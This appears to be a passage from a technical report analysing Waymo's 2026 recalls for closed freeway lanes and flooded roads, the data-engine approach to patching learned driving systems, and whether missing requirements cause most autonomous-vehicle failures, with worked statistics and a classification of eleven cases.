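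In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms. In the amended version of 2 July, it wrote that the new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, ranked them "more appropriately" against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. It said it had also improved how it identified planned closures and made remote assistance better able to help a car that had entered one.

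The remedy addressed both recognition and ranking, so it doesn't show which had failed. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. A week after its cars returned to freeways, Waymo submitted an amended filing that still described the defect with "and/or", leaving open whether one or both had failed.

Another possible fault is that Waymo's requirements didn't cover what a car should do once inside a construction zone. Its cars entered these zones and continued "at speed" inside them. Engineers who expect a car to stay out of closed lanes may never specify what it should do after entering one. The remedy's additions for cars already inside a zone would fit such a gap. However, Waymo may already have required cars to slow down in construction zones, and the software may have failed to apply the rule because it did not detect that the car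 was in one.

The right behaviour is also less obvious inside a construction zone than outside one. A car that stops may block work vehicles, while one that continues at freeway speed endangers anyone working behind the cones. Slowing down at the first sign of a possible construction zone is a sensible compromise, because it does not require certainty that the zone is there.

### More closed lanes in the autumn

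Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. By 29 June, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update. According to Rivers, the filing for the next recall, 26E-086, lists another 11 events. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes parts of that filing, and *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the dates that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used.

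| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo records eight closed-lane events |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to the DMV |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes"; a car tries to pass a highway patrol roadblock on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones, according to the recall filing |
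| 11 November | California's freeway ban takes effect |
| 17 November | The DMV's ban becomes public; Waymo says it has also restricted freeway trips in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E-086, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The two groups of three cars may be separate, in which case the cars on US 101 probably belong to the first eight events. Or they may be the same cars, with a wrong date in one account. The date affects how to judge the update, because cars that entered a closure on 5 November did so before Waymo released it. If the filing's date of 9 November is right, three cars entered closed lanes three days after the release, but neither Rivers nor Wilkins reports whether those cars had received the update. The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests the update was meant to keep cars away from closures, which would not have helped a car that met one unexpectedly.

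The recurrence shows that the June remedy was not enough, but not which part of it fell short. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both detection and response. He attributes the phrase to the DMV but links to the recall filing.

The timing doesn't establish the cause either. The count begins on 1 October, more than three months after freeway trips resumed. If no car entered a closure during the summer, a later software release or an expansion of freeway service might have caused the new events. But the June remedy may have been inadequate from the start if Waymo only began counting in October. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, which uses a different set of sensors and was not part of the June recall.

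### The freeway ban

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway trips an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department noted that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May.

The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV can set this standard without knowing whether detection, response or both failed, because Waymo has to show that both now work.

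Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply. It continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. In its recall statement, Waymo attributed the closed-lane events to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal. Rivers reports that as of 30 November the company had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim one.

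Waymo's best defence is that none of the 24 events caused a collision or an injury. The company also reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over comparable distances. But that comparison covers all of its driving, so it is weak evidence about construction zones, where cars spend little time and people may be working on foot. The word "unusual" also hardly fits an error that seven cars made on one day. The public accounts don't give the number of closures that Waymo's cars passed correctly.

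### The car that slowed for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, saying they tend to slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

In this account, the software detected the water, recognised that it might be impassable, and responded, which largely rules out a failure to see the flood. The rules covered a flooded lane on a fast road but allowed the car to keep going, which suggests that the requirement itself was wrong.

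A plausible reason for such a rule is that most water on a road is shallow, and slowing down is the right response to a large puddle. Stopping on a fast road also risks a collision from behind. The software probably could not measure the depth, because a camera or lidar sensor detects the surface of muddy water and not the road beneath it. A car that only slows down can still enter water deep enough to float it.

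The evidence for a wrong requirement is good but incomplete. Waymo may have required its cars to stop for impassable water, and the planner may have classified this water as passable despite the perception software's warning, which would be a performance failure. The description of the defect fits a wrong rule better because it links the behaviour to faster roads, whereas errors in estimating depth should also occur on slow ones. But a learned planner could have picked up the same pattern from its training data without an engineer specifying it.

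### In what sense were these situations unspecified?

Roadworks and floods appear in standard descriptions of driving conditions, such as PAS 1883 (2020), a British specification for describing an operational design domain (ODD). Permits also describe the ODD, usually in broad terms. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reports that Waymo's first driverless testing permit covered day and night driving on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph. A highway with two lanes closed for roadworks still fits that description.

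A requirement can name a condition without specifying what the car should do in it. An engineer who reads "The system operates on roads with construction zones" learns that the car will encounter cones, but not when it may cross a line of them. "Do not enter a closed lane" is more useful, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence of a closure must be or which emergencies justify entering the lane. For floods, the missing details might include the maximum depth the car may drive through and what it should do when it can't determine the depth.

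Waymo had probably specified some response to both hazards, since its software slowed for the flood and the company described construction zones as having the wrong priority. If requirements were missing, they were more detailed ones, such as how to rank a closure against a merging truck or how to leave a closed lane after entering it. The Phoenix events were most likely performance failures, because Waymo almost certainly required its cars to obey closure signs and reports that they did not recognise them. The causes of the Bay Area and autumn events remain undetermined.

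### Narrowing the conditions of operation

Waymo first responded to the flood by narrowing the ODD, which it could do without waiting for new software that was better at assessing water. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, confirms that all the affected vehicles had received this interim remedy and that the final one was still in development.

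Like a rule against driving in snow, the restriction works only if the company can tell when it applies. A freeway ban is easy to enforce because freeway locations are fixed and mapped. A restriction based on flood risk is less reliable because a burst water main can flood a road in dry weather. A list of planned construction zones can also be wrong, since a crew may start early, change the layout or close a lane without notice. Koopman argues that this makes temporary operating restrictions hard to get right, and doubts that a company can track every hazard in real time.

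The April restrictions in Phoenix support his argument, since seven cars entered Bay Area construction zones less than a month after the last Phoenix event. The restrictions may still have prevented other entries. But when a restriction relies on a list of known closures, the car must still be able to recognise a closure that is missing from the list.

A complete freeway ban avoids that problem on freeways, but it also prevents every freeway trip the cars would have made safely. Construction zones remain in the rest of the ODD, because Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, where crews also close lanes with cones and where the Cruise car drove into wet concrete.

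## Is patching after incidents a way of writing requirements late?

After its cars made mistakes around closed lanes and floods, Waymo changed its software, its maps or its operating area, as it had done earlier for poles and gates. Such a patch works as a late requirement if it adds a rule, or a test that every later release must pass. Retraining alone adds neither, so although it may change how the car behaves, it doesn't record what behaviour the developer will accept.

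### How the data engine works

Tesla and Waymo both turn incidents into new software through a loop called the data engine, a term Andrej Karpathy popularized while he led Tesla's AI work. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that he described the loop as building a dataset, training a network, deploying it, adding its errors to the training set, and repeating. By 2021, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla had taken the data for a new version of Autopilot through seven rounds of "shadow mode", in which new software runs in customers' cars without controlling them. The final dataset held a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects.

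The loop starts with triggers, programs that pick out events worth keeping, because a large fleet records far more than a company can store and most of it is uneventful. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Tesla uses explicit rules, small neural networks that look for particular scenes, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what happened. Such comparisons would probably have flagged the towed pickup in Phoenix. Waymo searches its driving records with a separate AI model, the Critic, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists feedback from riders and communities as another source.

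The company then uploads the selected events, and people or software label them. Some labels go beyond naming objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company generates better alternative behaviours for the events the Critic flags and trains the driving software on those behaviours.

After retraining, engineers test the new software on old failures. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, showed a clip in which a Tesla got too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. When newer software drove through a simulation of the same scene, it left more room. Tesla can also alter a recording, such as by making a car in the next lane cut across. In a plain replay, other vehicles don't respond to what the car does, so Waymo uses simulated traffic that does.

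The last step is release. Waymo (2025) describes a steering committee and a Safety Board that help decide whether the remaining risk meets targets set in advance. New software may then reach the fleet in stages, as the school bus hotfix did over 12 days.

### Each incident as a new requirement

There is a good argument that patching after incidents is a way of writing requirements, because each round can produce the class of situations and the acceptable behaviour that a requirement needs. Tesla may have had no standard for how much room to leave a pedestrian with a dog, but after the incident it had a scene, a preferred response and a way to test for it.

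Safety engineers describe their work in similar terms. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) summarises the approach of ISO 21448 as repeatedly finding and mitigating triggering events that expose requirements gaps or other insufficiencies, which produces a growing catalogue of scenarios. Koopman and Wagner write in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the requirements are "implicit in training data".

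For some behaviour, examples may be the only practical way to write requirements. Elluswamy describes a car that steers around a giant puddle on a two-way road by using the oncoming lane, with a long view ahead and nobody coming. People can easily judge that one scene, but a general rule that weighs a puddle against the risk of the oncoming lane is very hard to write. Courts also build up law from individual cases, and those cases set requirements.

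### What a training example leaves out

But unlike a judge's ruling, a training example comes without reasons. Suppose engineers add 30 clips of cars keeping clear of a pickup being towed backwards at an angle. The network might learn to avoid pickups that travel backwards, vehicles behind tow trucks, or anything that keeps sticking out into its lane. All of these fit the clips, but they would make a car behave differently behind a towed tree. A reviewer could notice that a written rule about pickups left out trees. Watching the clips would not show what the network had learned.

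*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) lists "No requirements" as a problem of machine learning, along with training data that is hard to validate. This seems to contradict Koopman's remark with Wagner, but the difference is small in practice because nobody can review an implicit requirement.

Somebody also has to decide which class of situations an incident belongs to. In an article for the computing association USENIX, Google describes asking engineers who write up an outage to consider what would prevent an entire class of incidents, not only the one that happened. In a data engine, the class may depend on how an engineer set a trigger to search for similar clips, and possibly nobody reviewed that setting as a safety decision.

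Later training can also undo an improvement, because many behaviours depend on the same network weights. *SAIL* (2026), a study of how software predicts the paths of road users, notes that existing methods for improving rare cases can reduce accuracy in common ones. Elluswamy calls this the "whack-a-mole problem". His solution is to train a model large enough to learn from all the data at once and to test for new faults before release. Waymo's school bus violations, which followed a change to its prediction software, show why such tests matter. The cars were already supposed to stay stopped, so a written requirement didn't prevent the violations, but it does give testers something to check each release against.

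The test set, rather than the training data, is therefore the part of a data engine that most resembles a requirements document. When a replayed failure has a clear pass mark, a tester can judge whether the system's behavior is acceptable without making any further decisions. The test also still applies after the network is retrained, because the scene and the pass mark stay the same.

A test based on an incident covers only one scene. Engineers still have to decide how much room is enough, and whether the software must also pass with a child, in rain or on a faster road. Writing those decisions down amounts to writing a requirement. Neither Tesla nor Waymo publishes its full test set, so outsiders can't tell how often engineers do this.

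### What different remedies leave behind

Companies can also patch a system without retraining it. Waymo's recalls include several kinds of remedy, and the resulting requirement is much easier to read from some than from others.

| Remedy | Example | What remains to read | How the protection can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Better recognition of construction zones, if Waymo achieved it this way | Usually only the aim | A later release changes the network |
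| Explicit rule or priority | Staying stopped for a school bus ranks above making way for other vehicles | A rule that testers can check | The software misreads the scene |
| Map change | Hard road edges near utility poles | A mapping rule and the edges themselves | The road changes |
| Narrower ODD | No driverless freeway trips | A clear limit, if the boundary is fixed | The company lifts the limit, or cannot tell when it applies |
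| Remote assistance | More help for cars inside a construction zone | Instructions to staff, seldom public | Staff answer wrongly or too late |

Waymo's June 2026 remedy for freeway construction zones combined several of these. Most items in the filing that NHTSA published state an aim, such as better recognition or a better response to emergency vehicles inside a zone, without defining success. The item closest to a requirement is that the car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. It specifies a condition and a response, but not a speed or a required level of certainty. Waymo had already tried a patch, making operational changes after cars entered construction zones in April, but cars entered zones seven more times in May.

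The school bus remedy is easier to interpret, because a tester could build a test scene from Waymo's description of the new priority. But the description covers only behaviour, which Waymo could have produced with a hand-written rule, retraining or both.

Developers can also keep explicit rules outside the learned driver. Koopman's 2018 presentation recommends pairing a complex "doer" with a simple "checker", conventional software that triggers a safe response when the doer's commands would be dangerous. A patch to such a checker is a written requirement that engineers can review. Waymo's comparable validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, but Waymo describes it as AI-based, so parts of it may be as hard to inspect as the learned driver. A checker also can't keep a car out of a closed lane if no part of the system has recognised the closure.

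### Estimating what the fleet has not met

Even perfect patches leave open how many kinds of situation the fleet has yet to meet. The Good–Turing estimate, a formula published in 1953, gives a partial answer from the events a company has already collected. An analyst sorts n events into types and counts N1, the number of types that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is then about

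N1 / n

In an invented example, a company has collected 1,000 events, and 250 types occurred only once. An estimated 250/1,000, or 25%, of the next events would be of a new type, even if engineers had perfectly fixed every type they had seen.

The formula works because types seen once are good evidence about types not seen at all. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all events, the chance that it occurs exactly once in n independent events is n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected value of N1, and dividing by n gives

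E(N1) / n = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the share of one type multiplied by the chance that none of n − 1 events was of that type. The sum is the expected share of events that belong to types still unseen after n − 1 events, and one more event hardly changes it. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes that the estimate needs no assumption about how common each type is.

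*STADS* (2018) applied the formula to software testing, using a program that feeds altered files to an image-processing library and records the path each one takes through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million files, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so about 7 in every million further files would reveal a new path. After 24 hours the rate had fallen below 1 in a million. Robotaxi companies could publish the same ratio for their flagged events, and its trend would show whether new kinds of event were becoming rarer.

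The ratio depends heavily on how finely the analyst describes events, as the count of causes did in the mattress case. If the analyst merged the 250 single-event types in pairs, for example "mattress on the road" with "sofa on the road", N1 would fall to zero and so would the estimate, even though the events were the same. The estimate also covers only events that the triggers can flag, and a car that drives past a closure sign with high confidence may not set off any of them.

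Another assumption is that future events come from the same mixture as past ones. This fails when a fleet enters a new city, starts using freeways or operates in its first winter. In a software test described in *STADS*, a forecast made after ten minutes put the share of code covered five minutes later at 71.7%, but it reached 83.3% because the testing program had adapted how it chose files. A company also changes its sampling when it rewrites its triggers or opens a new market.

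### Testing whether a fix works

A different calculation shows how much testing a single fix needs. If a car fails in a share p of encounters with some situation, the chance that it gets through m independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

If a car passes 300 construction zones without a mistake, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. That is weak reassurance for a common situation, because a fleet that met 1,000 construction zones a day could still fail at ten of them.

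Rare situations take much longer to test. If cars meet a situation once in a million miles and the fleet drives two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in late 2025, 300 encounters take almost three years. Any release in that time may change the behaviour, and strictly speaking the count would then start again. Simulation is faster, but a thousand replays of one clip don't count as a thousand independent encounters. On the road, 50 cars passing the same row of cones in one night don't count as 50 independent encounters either.

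Koopman applied similar reasoning to the whole vehicle. To check a rate of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, he suggested testing for 300 million to 1 billion miles. The lower figure matches the 3/m rule if no mishap occurs. The upper figure equals about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

### A very large number of rare surprises

Koopman's main objection to patching is that a billion miles of driving might still reveal very little. He compares two possible worlds where a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

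| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of types seen in a billion miles | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every type seen | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
| Good–Turing estimate before the fixes | Almost 0% | About 99% |

The first three rows are Koopman's, and the last applies the Good–Turing formula to his figures. Engineers can tell which world they are in from the share of types seen only once, but not from the total number of surprises, which would be about 1,000 in either world.

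Risk has a heavy tail when many rare types of hazard together make up much of it. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that with such a tail, a "drive/fail/fix" process might never reach acceptable safety. He concludes that cars must be able to detect when they face something new. *Positive Trust Balance* adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might be too expensive.

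New combinations of familiar things lengthen the tail of rare situations. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The software may recognise the person, pole and sign in both scenes, but the car has to behave differently. It is allowed to drive on from the fixed sign once the way is clear, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the other sign to "slow".

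*Dash2Sim* (2026) makes a similar point about work zones, which can combine rare objects, layouts and behaviour. Each extra hour of fleet driving brings mostly common scenes, so further rare events become more expensive to collect.

### The developers' reply

Developers reply that larger fleets encounter rarer events and that simulation can produce events no car has encountered. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles on the road and tens of billions in simulation. Developers also expect large models to cope with situations missing from their training data. Elluswamy says that Tesla's software drove in China when first released there, despite having been trained on no Chinese data. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge, to recognise situations such as a burning vehicle ahead. The model can prompt the car to turn around even if the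 lanes past the vehicle are clear.

Koopman's arithmetic assumes that fixing one type of surprise fixes only that type, and the point about generalisation is the most serious challenge to it. If each fix also covered 49 unseen types, with no overlap, then fixing the roughly 1,000 types seen in the world with 100,000 types would remove half of all surprises and double the distance driven between them.

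Waymo's safety record gives this reply some support. The company reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and the cars can't have been trained on every scene they got through safely. A car can often avoid a solid object without identifying it.

The evidence is weaker for situations where the car has to understand a rule. Elluswamy showed selected clips from China but gave no failure rate. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* warns that training meant to fix a problem may not work, and cites the attempt to train Waymo's cars to stop for Austin's school buses. In the same essay, Koopman sees the industry's reliance on remote assistants as an admission that companies cannot catch every rare case in advance.

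Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what engineers have thought of. Learned simulators weaken this objection because they can vary a scene in ways nobody specified, but an engineer still chooses which situation to test, such as a car cutting in. Waymo acknowledges that driverless operation reveals novel situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

### Looking for gaps before an incident

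Engineers can also search for missing requirements through analysis. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control, not only of parts. Analysts first list the losses and hazards to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each control action, they then ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action and write requirements to prevent it.

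For example, this might expose a gap in the requirements for remote assistance. If staff confirm too late that a car may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, the car blocks traffic. Staff might answer late because too many cars have sent requests at once, and a power cut is an obvious cause of such a surge. An analyst could have found the weakness behind Waymo's delays in San Francisco this way, although it is much easier to trace in hindsight.

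Some of the evidence that STPA finds more than older methods comes from a small experiment. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements than two traditional techniques, but the students, who were inexperienced, took longer to apply it. The experiment did not test whether the requirements would have prevented accidents.

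*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied the method to a fully automated vehicle project at Continental, a car-parts supplier, and identified 176 hazards and 129 unsafe scenarios. These are also only counts, and a long list may still omit a hazard that later causes an incident.

A more useful measure is how many real incidents an analysis would have prevented. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the engineers had done it at the start. This is better evidence, but it concerns the reliability of online services, and Google was judging its own systems in hindsight. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process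 Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime.

STPA was available to Waymo before all of its recalls. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls the method important for complex systems and describes a customised hazard analysis for the software that controls the car's behaviour. The later incidents don't prove that these analyses were ineffective, because the public doesn't see the gaps they helped Waymo close.

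The method may also work less well for newer designs. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), earlier studies of automated driving focused on particular modules of conventional systems and did not comprehensively analyse end-to-end systems. A single end-to-end network has no separate planner whose commands analysts can examine one at a time.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It has long lists of topics for the developer to consider, which can prompt a team to discuss a hazard before a car encounters it. Koopman was a lead author of the standard, so his support for it is not independent evidence that it works.

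The standard also connects patching to written claims. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that developers must use fleet data to check whether the safety case still holds, and take countermeasures when it does not. For a claim that cars stay stopped for school buses, a safety performance indicator might be the number of illegal passings per thousand school buses encountered. According to the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo found its school bus defect in a similar way, when its engineers investigated a rising rate of passings.

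An indicator can only test a claim somebody has thought to make. The 2024 paper discusses how a developer can know that its indicators cover the whole safety case, and proposes further indicators to check the existing ones. No published study appears to have counted the hazards that UL 4600 safety cases revealed before an incident did.

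## Do missing requirements cause most failures of learned driving systems?

Koopman's warning about a very large number of rare surprises is one version of a bolder claim, that missing requirements cause most failures of learned driving systems. Hogan gave a popular version after Waymo's November 2026 recalls. Waymo's robotaxis, Hogan wrote, seem very adept in normal road conditions but have trouble when something unexpected happens, and there are "a million more what-ifs" for them to encounter. As an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

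1. In conventional safety-critical software, most errors behind accidents lie in the requirements.
2. Engineers who train a component on data leave more of its behaviour unstated than engineers who write rules.
3. The incidents on public record involve situations that nobody had specified.
4. Therefore, missing requirements cause most failures of learned driving systems.

Missing requirements may cause most failures of learned driving systems, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Training a system does leave more unstated than programming one. However, the figures for conventional software are weaker evidence than they appear, and engineers had considered the situation in several of the best-documented incidents.

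### The record of conventional software

The older studies provide little support for "most". The spacecraft errors Lutz studied caused no accidents, and Leveson's conclusion comes from long experience, not a published count. In the remaining study, HSE attributed about 15 of 34 industrial incidents to inadequate specification. Those incidents were not a random sample, but even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 29% to 61%.

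Requirements errors include wrong and misunderstood requirements as well as missing ones. If requirements errors caused 60% of accidents and half of those errors were omissions, missing requirements would account for 30% of accidents.

There is also reason to expect performance failures to make up a larger share of failures in learned systems than in the spacecraft and industrial controllers of the older studies, though nobody has measured how much larger. Engineers can test a hand-written program against its requirements and correct most of the deviations they find. The mistakes that remain are disproportionately ones that such tests can't catch, because the requirements themselves were wrong or incomplete. But engineers may know exactly what they want from a neural network that detects pedestrians and still be unable to bring its miss rate to zero.

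### What learning leaves unstated

Developers use learned components largely because they can handle many situations that nobody specified. Unspecified situations are rare, so they cause most failures only if cars fail in them at a much higher rate than in specified ones.

Suppose that a share u of a fleet's miles takes place in situations that no requirement covers. The cars fail at rate g in those situations and at rate k everywhere else. The share of failures that come from gaps is then

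u·g / (u·g + (1 − u)·k)

If u, the share of miles driven in situations missing from the requirements, is 1%, missing requirements cause most failures only when cars fail more than 99 times as often per mile in those situations as elsewhere. The table below uses invented rates, in failures per million miles.

| | Early software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in unspecified situations (g) | 20 | 20 |
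| Failure rate elsewhere (k) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Overall failure rate | 1.19 | 0.30 |
| Share of failures from gaps | 17% | 67% |

The improved software fails a tenth as often in situations the engineers had specified, and just as often in all others. The fleet has about a quarter as many failures, but missing requirements have gone from a minor cause to the main one. They could therefore come to cause most failures simply because developers fix everything else first. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened, because no company appears to have published figures for u, g or k. The value of u also depends on how finely an analyst describes the situations.

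Learned systems probably generalise better about some things than others. Hogan describes driving as social behaviour, in which people wave each other through junctions and work out whose turn it is when the signals fail. The rolling roadblock that a Waymo car tried to pass is an example, but Hogan doubted that the attempt would have ended very badly, because the cars are good at avoiding collisions. If this is generally true, missing requirements cause a larger share of traffic violations and blocked roads than of injuries, so whether they cause most failures depends on what counts as a failure.

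Missing requirements do not explain every failure. A Waymo car hit a utility pole, a solid and familiar obstacle, partly because its software had given the pole a low damage score. In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman asks how that score got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

### Which failures become public

The incidents on public record are a poor sample of all failures, because strange crashes attract more attention. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 failures, 900 in situations that its requirements cover and 100 in situations that they don't. If journalists and investigators look into 1% of the 900 and 20% of the 100, the public learns of 9 failures of the first kind and 20 of the second. Missing requirements then appear to cause 69% of failures when they actually cause 10%.

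Recalls similarly tend to cover failures tied to a specific type of situation. A recall report has to describe a defect, which is easier when two cars hit the same crooked pickup than when a detector misses slightly too many cyclists in many different places. Each of Waymo's eight recalls describes a type of situation. In the pickup filing that NHTSA published, Waymo wrote that it was reporting "due to the unique characteristics of these collisions", and rated both as low in severity.

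Which failures become known also depends on who is recording. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing illegally, so the school district could count Waymo's violations. Similar mistakes at an ordinary crosswalk might have gone unnoticed.

Public data can also undercount failures caused by missing requirements, because a car that behaves oddly in an unspecified situation but hits nothing may leave no public record. None of Waymo's 24 closed-lane events involved a collision, and outsiders know the total only because the company filed recalls.

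### Eleven cases, classified

In *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Parks counts the June 2026 recall as Waymo's sixth. Waymo filed two more on 19 November, bringing the total to eight. The table below adds the Uber and Cruise crashes and the two Tesla trailer crashes, counted as one case. The classifications are this report's own reading of the public documents, not findings by NHTSA, the NTSB or the companies.

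| Case | Best reading | Main reason | Other plausible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup (February 2024) | Performance failure | The cars hit a vehicle ahead after predicting its path wrongly | Gap |
| Waymo, utility pole (June 2024) | Undetermined | The origin of the low damage score is not public | Gap, wrong requirement, performance failure |
| Waymo, chains and gates (May 2025) | Performance failure | Waymo was already working to reduce these collisions | Gap |
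| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | Requirements conflict | Making way for priority vehicles outranked staying stopped | Performance failure |
| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | Wrong requirement | The car detected the water and slowed, but did not stop | Performance failure |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones (June 2026) | Undetermined | Waymo gives two causes joined by "and/or" | All four types |
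| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | Undetermined | The public description covers both detection and response | All four types |
| Waymo, police hand signals (November 2026) | Undetermined | The rule for an officer who is out of view is not public | Gap, wrong requirement, performance failure |
| Tesla, trailer crashes (2016 and 2019) | Wrong requirement | The software let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic | Gap |
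| Uber, Tempe (2018) | Undetermined | Wrong labels, discarded tracking history and a missing goal all contributed | Gap, wrong requirement, performance failure |
| Cruise, San Francisco (2023) | Wrong requirement | The rule for side impacts let the car move without locating the person it had hit | Gap, performance failure |

None of the eleven cases is best explained by a missing requirement. This doesn't prove that missing requirements are rare, because five cases are undetermined and each could involve one. The next table shows how the totals change when the doubtful cases are reclassified.

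| | Best reading | Undetermined cases counted as gaps | Undetermined cases counted as performance failures | Highest plausible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong requirement | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Requirements conflict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Performance failure | 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Undetermined | 5 | 0 | 0 | |

Even if every undetermined case were a gap, gaps would account for only five of the eleven cases. A majority would also require reclassifying at least one case where the documents favour another reading, such as the towed pickup. That is possible, but applying the same generosity to performance failures would raise their count to ten of the eleven.

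The older, broader thesis that flawed requirements of any kind cause most accidents fits the cases somewhat better. It fits four of the six that have a clear interpretation: the floods, the school buses, the Tesla crashes and the Cruise crash. These six cases were chosen for their prominence, so they can't support a much stronger conclusion.

The totals also depend on the unit of counting. Counting individual events gives at least 62 in the same documents. These include 16 collisions with chains and gates and 13 school bus passings, of which 12 led to citations and an earlier one, according to the filing NHTSA published, did not. The six Phoenix construction events would move to performance failures, because Waymo reports that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. There would then be 24 performance failures, 13 conflicts, 4 wrong requirements and 21 undetermined events. Wrong requirements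 would go from the largest of the definite groups to the smallest.

### What the crash statistics record

Larger datasets are less dependent on famous cases, but none of the published ones appears to record whether a requirement was missing.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018) came closest to assigning causes. It analysed 5,328 disengagements reported by companies testing in California, and attributed 64% to problems in the machine-learning system or to its late decisions. This breakdown identifies which part of the car failed, but not whether a requirement was missing. The cars of that period were also far less capable than today's robotaxis.

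Many of the crashes in California's reports may not be failures of the driving system. In the 322 crashes that Li and colleagues analysed, the rear of the automated car was damaged most often, which suggests that other vehicles frequently ran into it. The damage looks the same whether the car stopped properly at a red light, as required, or braked hard for a plastic bag, which probably violates its requirements. About three-quarters of the crashes caused only slight damage.

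Li and colleagues also looked for causes, using a method that other researchers had applied to pedestrian crashes. They identified two significant factors in crashes at intersections: habitual violations and expectations of certain behaviour. A driver who assumes that another car will give way would be an example of the second. These factors concern how road users behave and don't cover what a developer had specified.

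The federal data have similar limits. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving systems. Palit and colleagues started with 2,703 of these records, each with 137 fields, and reduced them to 2,380 records with 31 variables. Most of the crashes happened in daylight and clear weather while the car was going straight ahead.

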